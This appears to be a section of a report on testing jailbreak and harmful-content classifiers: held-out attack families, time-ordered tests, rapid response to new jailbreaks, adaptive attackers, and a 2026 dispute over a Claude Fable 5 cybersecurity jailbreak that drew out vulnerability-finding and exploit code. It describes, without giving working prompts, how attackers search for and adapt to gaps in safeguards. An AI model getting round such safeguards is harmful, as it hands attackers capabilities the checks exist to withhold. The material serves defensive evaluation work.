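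IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.871 for the larger 3.0 model on a pool of several public benchmarks. IBM notes that it did not account for overlap between the benchmarks and competing models' training data, but any such overlap would favour those models over IBM's. The pooled score doesn't show which kinds of harm the model misses. IBM has since released newer versions, and NVIDIA's results below include version 3.3.

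*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's latest guard, a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text. On text alone, it averaged an F1 of 0.85 across three prompt benchmarks, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3Guard. The training data includes synthetic jailbreaks, but the paper reports no test on a jailbreak strategy held out of training.

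On multilingual prompts, the two guards' averages were almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.853. The tie depends on one benchmark, a culturally adapted version of Aegis, on which NVIDIA's guard scored 0.97 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.86. Aegis is NVIDIA's dataset. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), NVIDIA used the CultureGuard process described earlier to make its multilingual training data. The adapted test probably has a similar origin. Without this benchmark, NVIDIA's guard would average 0.837 and Qwen3Guard 0.851.

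The paper gives an average false-positive rate of 3.0% on three sets of harmless images, such as diagrams and scanned documents. Most of the errors were on documents, which can look like private information. The 3.0% figure is weak evidence of the false-positive rate on ordinary chat.

### Languages outside the training data

Singh and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their guard on 12 languages and tested it on two others, Vietnamese and Russian. They also tested Gemma 3-4B, the general model they built the guard from. They scored both models by average F1 on LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark.

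| Language | In guard training? | Gemma 3-4B | NVIDIA's guard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.009 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.031 |
| Korean | Yes | 0.674 | 0.689 | 0.015 |
| Chinese | Yes | 0.702 | 0.741 | 0.039 |
| Thai | Yes | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.048 |
| Vietnamese | No | 0.676 | 0.719 | 0.043 |
| Russian | No | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.033 |

Guard training helped about as much in the two new languages, Vietnamese and Russian, as in the five familiar ones. This is fairly good evidence of transfer, because the comparison with Gemma partly controls for some languages being harder than others. But the gains are small in all seven languages, and Gemma's pretraining covered more than 140 languages. Vietnamese and Russian are also widely written, so the result may not hold for a language such as Amharic.

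Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark, its F1 in strict mode was 0.921 in English and averaged 0.839 in 30 less common languages. In loose mode, which counts "controversial" content as safe, the scores were 0.748 and 0.439. The Qwen Team presents the strict-mode results as strong generalization to languages with little training data. Those results are good, but the larger drop in loose mode suggests that the guard is less certain in these languages and often labels content "controversial" that it would label "unsafe" in English. A company that switched from strict to loose mode would lose far more protection in these languages than in English.

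WildGuard did worse on the same benchmark. Its score fell from 0.939 in English to 0.173 in Arabic, presumably because its training data is mostly English. A guard built on a language model therefore won't necessarily handle other languages.

### OpenAI's policy-reading models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. When a new kind of harm appears, a company can write a new policy without first collecting examples. A thorough test would therefore keep some types of policy out of training, as well as some types of attack.

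CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, a summary of OpenAI's results, reports how accurately the models applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general model.

These figures look low partly because the model has to be right on every policy at once. With five policies, a model that is right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. The improvement from 32.5% to 46.3% suggests that extra training helped the model apply policies, though some of it could come from test policies that resemble the training ones. The test also doesn't measure recall on disguised attacks. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on large labelled datasets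 can still do better on some complex risks.

### The reports side by side

The table gives the most relevant comparison for each classifier. Recall, F1, AUC and accuracy are different measures, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Classifier | What was new in the test | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | False-positive rate | What is hard to check |
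|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | Datasets | Recall 99.9% | Recall 97.5% | 0.4% familiar, 3.9% unfamiliar | Which strategies the datasets share |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 | Datasets and, according to Meta, attack types | — | Recall 97.5% | Set to 1% | The attack types, since the benchmark is private |
| Google DeepMind, selected probe | Public jailbreak wrappers; stories; long prompts | Recall 91.4% | Recall 97.6%; 57.5%; 97.0% | 0.7% on ordinary short prompts | Whether held-out types influenced tuning |
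| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Possibly the policies | — | Accuracy 46.3% under several policies | — | How similar the training policies were |
| IBM, Granite Guardian 3.0 (2024) | Public benchmarks | — | AUC 0.871 | — | Results by attack strategy |
| Alibaba, Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | Languages with little training data | F1 0.921 in English | F1 0.839 in 30 languages | — | Overlap between training data and benchmarks |
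| Allen Institute, WildGuard (2024) | A public benchmark | F1 0.889 on its own test set | F1 0.721 on OpenAI's dataset | — | How much of the drop comes from different labelling rules |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 | Vietnamese and Russian | F1 0.71 in five trained languages | F1 0.72 | 3.0% on harmless images | Training data that NVIDIA can't release |

Only the Google DeepMind row clearly includes attack strategies absent from the classifier's labelled training data, though the base model's pretraining data may well have included public jailbreaks.

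### Where outside tests disagree

Developers broadly reproduce each other's numbers on public benchmarks. Alibaba measured an F1 of 0.730 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 on WildGuard's test prompts, and NVIDIA measured 0.74. For Qwen3Guard, they measured 0.889 and 0.90, respectively. The large disagreements appear when someone changes the prompts or the type of attack.

The largest drop was for Qwen3Guard, whose accuracy fell to 33.8% on Young's newly written prompts. Since 135 of those 145 prompts were harmful, the guard must have caught between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones, far below the perfect recall Alibaba reports on HarmBench. Both results may be correct, because HarmBench's requests are mostly plain and many of Young's are not. The score could also depend on how Young counted the guard's "controversial" answers. IBM's Granite Guardian dropped much less, which suggests that the new prompts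 did not defeat every guard.

Outside results for Prompt Guard 2 also vary much more than one would expect from Meta's 97.5%. It caught only about half of the jailbreaks in Fomin's test, and its recall on prompt-extraction tools depended heavily on the tool. Neither result contradicts Meta's, because Fomin used a stricter threshold and Meta designed the classifier only for explicit attempts to override instructions. But a company can't assume that Meta's figure will apply to the attacks it receives.

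What a guard was built to detect can affect its performance more than whether it was trained on a given attack. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a paper on a rival classifier, reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4% of the attacks in HackAPrompt, a collection of prompt injections, while an earlier version of Semalith caught 99.4%. But Alibaba measured an F1 of 0.990 for Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench's harmful requests. Llama Guard is built to detect harmful content, which many injections don't contain. Granite Guardian 3.3 also came out ahead on plain harmful requests but behind on injections in the Semalith tests. A rival's developers chose these benchmarks, but the pattern matches Fomin's results for Llama Guard.

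*CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict when a guard's answer was wrong, and tested each one on a dataset held out from that training. Across 13 datasets, the small Granite Guardian 3.1 model was right about 58% of the time. The best method for predicting its errors was right 84% of the time and improved on the guard's accuracy in 11 of the 13 datasets. Many of the guard's mistakes therefore follow patterns that carry over from one dataset to another, so a company may be able to correct some of them without retraining the guard. The method brought no improvement on LLMail, the emails that contestants wrote to attack an AI assistant.

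None of these outside tests included a matched control. WildGuard would be a practical guard to test with one, because the Allen Institute released its training data. A researcher could label the jailbreaks in that data by strategy and run the control for each strategy. NVIDIA has also released much of its training data, so the researcher could repeat the experiment on a newer guard.

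## Keeping the test valid as classifiers are retrained and attackers adapt

Every result so far describes one version of a classifier. Developers keep retraining their classifiers, often on attacks that the last version missed in testing, so the next version's training data may include an attack family that was previously held out.

### How a held-out family wears out

A family can lose its value as a test long before anyone adds it to the training data.

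| What the team has done with the family | What later recall on it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Detection of a new family |
| Compared versions by their overall score on it | Detection of a nearly new family, slightly overstated |
| Read the missed attacks or tuned settings on them | How well the team has fixed misses it knows about |
| Trained on some of its attacks | Detection of a familiar family |

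Comparing scores does the least damage to the test's validity. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a classifier on 200 attacks from one family, and all ten have a true recall of 60%. If the versions made independent errors, the best would score about 65% by chance. Versions of one classifier share many of their errors, so the best score usually overstates recall by less than this.

Reading the missed attacks matters more, because it can help developers train the classifier on the same family even if no test attack enters the training data. If a classifier catches 38% of ethical appeals, a developer who reads the other 62% can see what they have in common and write training examples with the same feature. Recall might then rise to 95%. That improvement is useful, but the 95% is now a result on a familiar family and is not evidence of how the classifier will perform on the next unfamiliar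 one.

### A routine for renewing the test

Because each test uses up some of the held-out data, the developer needs a reserve of unopened families and a way to refill it. This routine would work for most teams:

1. Before training, seal several families and give the files to someone outside the classifier team.
2. When a new version is ready for release, open one sealed family and run the new version and the previous one on it, once each.
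3. Log the date, both versions, their thresholds and scores, and the names of anyone who read individual attacks.
4. Divide the opened family by payload. Put one part in the training data and the other in a regression set, which the team runs on every later version to check that it still catches old attacks.
5. Collect a new family to replace the opened one.

Testing both the old and new versions of the classifier is important because attack families differ so much in difficulty. If the old version scored 90% on last year's family and the new version scores 60% on this year's, the new family may just be harder. Running the old version on the new family shows whether it would have done any better, provided neither version was trained on that family. One family per release is still weak evidence, so a team with enough families in reserve should test on several at once.

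The person who keeps the sealed files also has to screen new training data against them at every retraining, since the classifier team can't remove attacks related to ones it has never seen. Even if nobody opens the files, a sealed family of public attacks can end up in the training data, because the team may buy a dataset that contains those attacks or switch to a newer base model whose training data describes them.

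It is hard to collect replacement attacks that allow a fair comparison between classifier versions. One source is outside researchers, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a program through which they can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. But people who search for attacks that get through will report only those. If they find 100 attacks that version 4 misses, version 4's recall on that set is zero by construction. Version 5 might catch 50 of them and be no better overall, because nobody has yet searched for what version 5 misses. Attacks taken from flagged traffic have the opposite bias, because the version that flagged them has 100% recall on them.

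A random sample of traffic labelled by people avoids both problems but is expensive. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the labellers have to read about a million messages to find 100. It is usually more practical to have people without access to the classifier write attacks. The developer can keep the reported jailbreaks in the regression set.

### Training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones

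A time-ordered test trains the classifier on attacks up to a certain date and tests it on later ones. *TESSERACT* used this design for malware classifiers. Unlike holding out families, a time-ordered test imitates what happens to a deployed classifier and doesn't require anyone to decide where one family ends and another begins.

The developer should date each attack by its first known appearance, not by the publication of the dataset that contains it. The harmless text should cover the same period as the attacks, or the classifier may learn to tell old text from new. The developer should also set the threshold using only data from before the cut-off.

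In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. Of the jailbreaks, 3,000 use templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreak templates. The team recovered 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 templates. For each day, it drew ten at random, giving more weight either to templates with many votes or to those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 jailbreaks came from a collection of forum posts, which the team relabelled because many of the original labels were wrong. Almost every jailbreak received its own harmful request, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

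The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month and ran it on the following nine. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The team then compared this fixed detector with two it retrained weekly, one on human labels and the other on the detector's own predictions, which required no human labels after the first month.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
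|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The second row is close to a matched control. If later jailbreaks were just harder to detect, a detector trained on everything up to the previous week would also miss more of them, and it doesn't. Most of the fixed detector's decline therefore comes from its unfamiliarity with the later jailbreaks, though the retrained detectors also had more training data.

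The decline is small, probably in part because many of the later attacks weren't new. The 76 templates supply 3,000 jailbreaks, an average of about 39 each, and a popular template can appear in the training month and again in the autumn with a different request inside it. In the two-way split, much of the test belongs in the "new payload" cell. If, for example, 80% of the last month's jailbreaks used templates from the training month and the fixed detector caught 99.8% of those, its overall recall of 94.5% that month would mean it caught only about 73% of the rest. A time-ordered test should report recall separately for templates that first appeared after the cut-off.

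The base model may also have read about the later attacks, because Meta released it in 2024, after all of them had circulated.

A second experiment shows how much the high scores depend on resemblance to earlier attacks. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack programs that don't appear in the dataset. They also tested a method they call active monitoring, which isn't trained on jailbreaks. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor separates the wrapper from the payload, tries the wrapper with ten other harmful requests, and flags it if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The results below are for attacks that worked.

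| Attack program | Retrained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

A detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks week after week caught only about one in eight from two families it had never trained on. This is a severe test because people wrote the training jailbreaks, while these were machine-generated. It is also a small one, since its 2,800 prompts use only 32 distinct attack strings from one family and 24 from the other. I still find it more informative about new families than the nine months of time-ordered results.

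The better use of active monitoring may be to find new attack families for people to label, which the routine above needs. It is not a replacement for the detector. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with 1% false positives, and it needs several extra model calls for each suspicious prompt.

The study also gives a reason to keep a regression set. When the team saved computing time by retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, recall at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the detector that was never retrained. Self-labelling that started from one week of human labels instead of a month gave 97.5% recall, again slightly worse than no retraining. A detector that learns from its own labels has a weakness with new families, because it adds any attack it misses to the training data as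 a harmless example.

### Learning a family from one example

If nobody can anticipate every attack family, a developer can try to learn each new one quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples this takes. The guards and chat models it used are old now, but its design is still useful.

The team chose six published jailbreak strategies and gave a guard model one or more successful examples of each. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy with different requests, and the team used these to update the guard. The team then measured the success of new attacks that used the same strategies and of altered versions that the guard had not been given. The test attacks also used different harmful requests from the training attacks.

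Fine-tuning the guard worked best of the five methods. With one observed example per strategy, it cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the altered versions, averaged over three chat models. Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. Average attack success over both test sets was about 12% without them and about 1.3% with all of them.

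Testing on altered versions separated methods that otherwise looked similar. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well on the original strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but lost much more of their advantage on the altered versions. The test on harmless text was less demanding, because the training queries and the queries used to measure refusals both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the guard's low refusal rate.

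The results are good evidence that a guard can learn a known family from very little data. They do not show how well it would handle families that nobody has observed, because it received an example of each of the six. Some of the altered versions also contained known techniques. One combined its strategy with misspellings, stray characters and translated words, which another of the six observed strategies already used.

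Researchers could use the published benchmark for the harder test by giving the guard examples of five strategies, measuring attack success on the sixth, and repeating this with each strategy held out. Developers can collect the same information whenever they open a sealed family, by recording recall before any training on it and then after one, five and 25 examples. A family with 40% recall at first and 95% after one example is a much smaller problem than one still at 60% after 25, at least if the developer will notice the first attack.

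Rapid response works only after somebody has detected a successful jailbreak, which is a serious limitation because the attacker can keep using the jailbreak until the update arrives. Peng and colleagues say the approach suits harms that build up over many exchanges better than harms a single answer could cause. They also warn that attackers who know how the guard updates itself may design attacks around it.

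### The attacker who searches

All of these tests use existing attacks, most of which were written without the tested classifier in mind. A real attacker can look for whatever gets through, starting with the attack family the classifier detects least well. Attackers can also try many times. If a classifier has 99% recall, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

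Attackers do better still when they adapt to a particular defence, as Zhang and colleagues showed with attacks optimised against each detector. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had defeated twelve published defences. *JailbreaksOverTime* explicitly assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't adapt to it, so its 99.7% figure doesn't measure performance against adaptive attackers.

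I think the objection is correct and limits what a developer may claim from a fixed test. A fixed held-out test is still useful because it measures whether a classifier's training carries over to kinds of attack it hasn't trained on. An adaptive test measures how much effort a capable person or program needs to get past this particular system. Neither result can be worked out from the other, since a classifier might generalise well across families and still have one weakness that a persistent attacker finds in an afternoon.

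The fixed test is easy enough to run on every retrained version, so it suits routine decisions, such as whether to keep a new batch of training data. It can also make an adaptive test unnecessary. If a classifier misses 60% of the attacks in an unfamiliar family, the developer knows it isn't ready without having experts attack it.

Adaptive testing is expensive, and its results depend on who does the attacking, as Anthropic's bounty programs showed. It is worth paying for before a major release, after a change in the system's design, and wherever one successful attack could do great harm. It also matters more when users can see immediately that they have been blocked, because they can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. For a shop's customer-service assistant, which mostly faces prompts copied from the web, held-out and time-ordered tests may be enough.

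### A dispute over one jailbreak

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed partly about what anyone can expect of a safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak in cybersecurity. Three days after the release, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

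The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that probably no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that holding every company to that standard would halt almost all new releases.

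It isn't clear that the government asked for perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* raised this as a possibility, but Sacks's complaint concerned one known flaw. A test can check whether a company has fixed a reported jailbreak, but not whether it blocks all jailbreaks.

No number of failed attacks can prove that a system blocks every jailbreak, though one successful attack disproves it. If a classifier catches all of 10,000 independent test attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, and that bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test set, not to a strategy that somebody invents next month. The thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5 before its release can't show that it would block new strategies either.

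The two sides also disagreed about whether the outputs were harmful. Recall can't settle that, because it is calculated from labels that are assumed to be correct. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it judged that the reported jailbreak fell within that margin. A test set for such a system should record how harmful each request is, because otherwise missing a probably harmless request counts as much as missing a request for ransomware.

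The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Like the same-strategy results in *Rapid Response*, this result covers a technique that was known when the classifier was trained, so it can't be used to estimate recall on other techniques. In the settlement, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary reported by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

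Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated zero regardless of the other factors. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to a famous software flaw. Its rating would have been higher in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw then, but is zero now because every scanner detects it. These ratings therefore also go out of date, and people would have to rate old jailbreaks again as the tools available to attackers change. Because the draft comes from the company whose model was in dispute, independent raters should score the same jailbreaks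 and compare their answers before any regulator relies on it.
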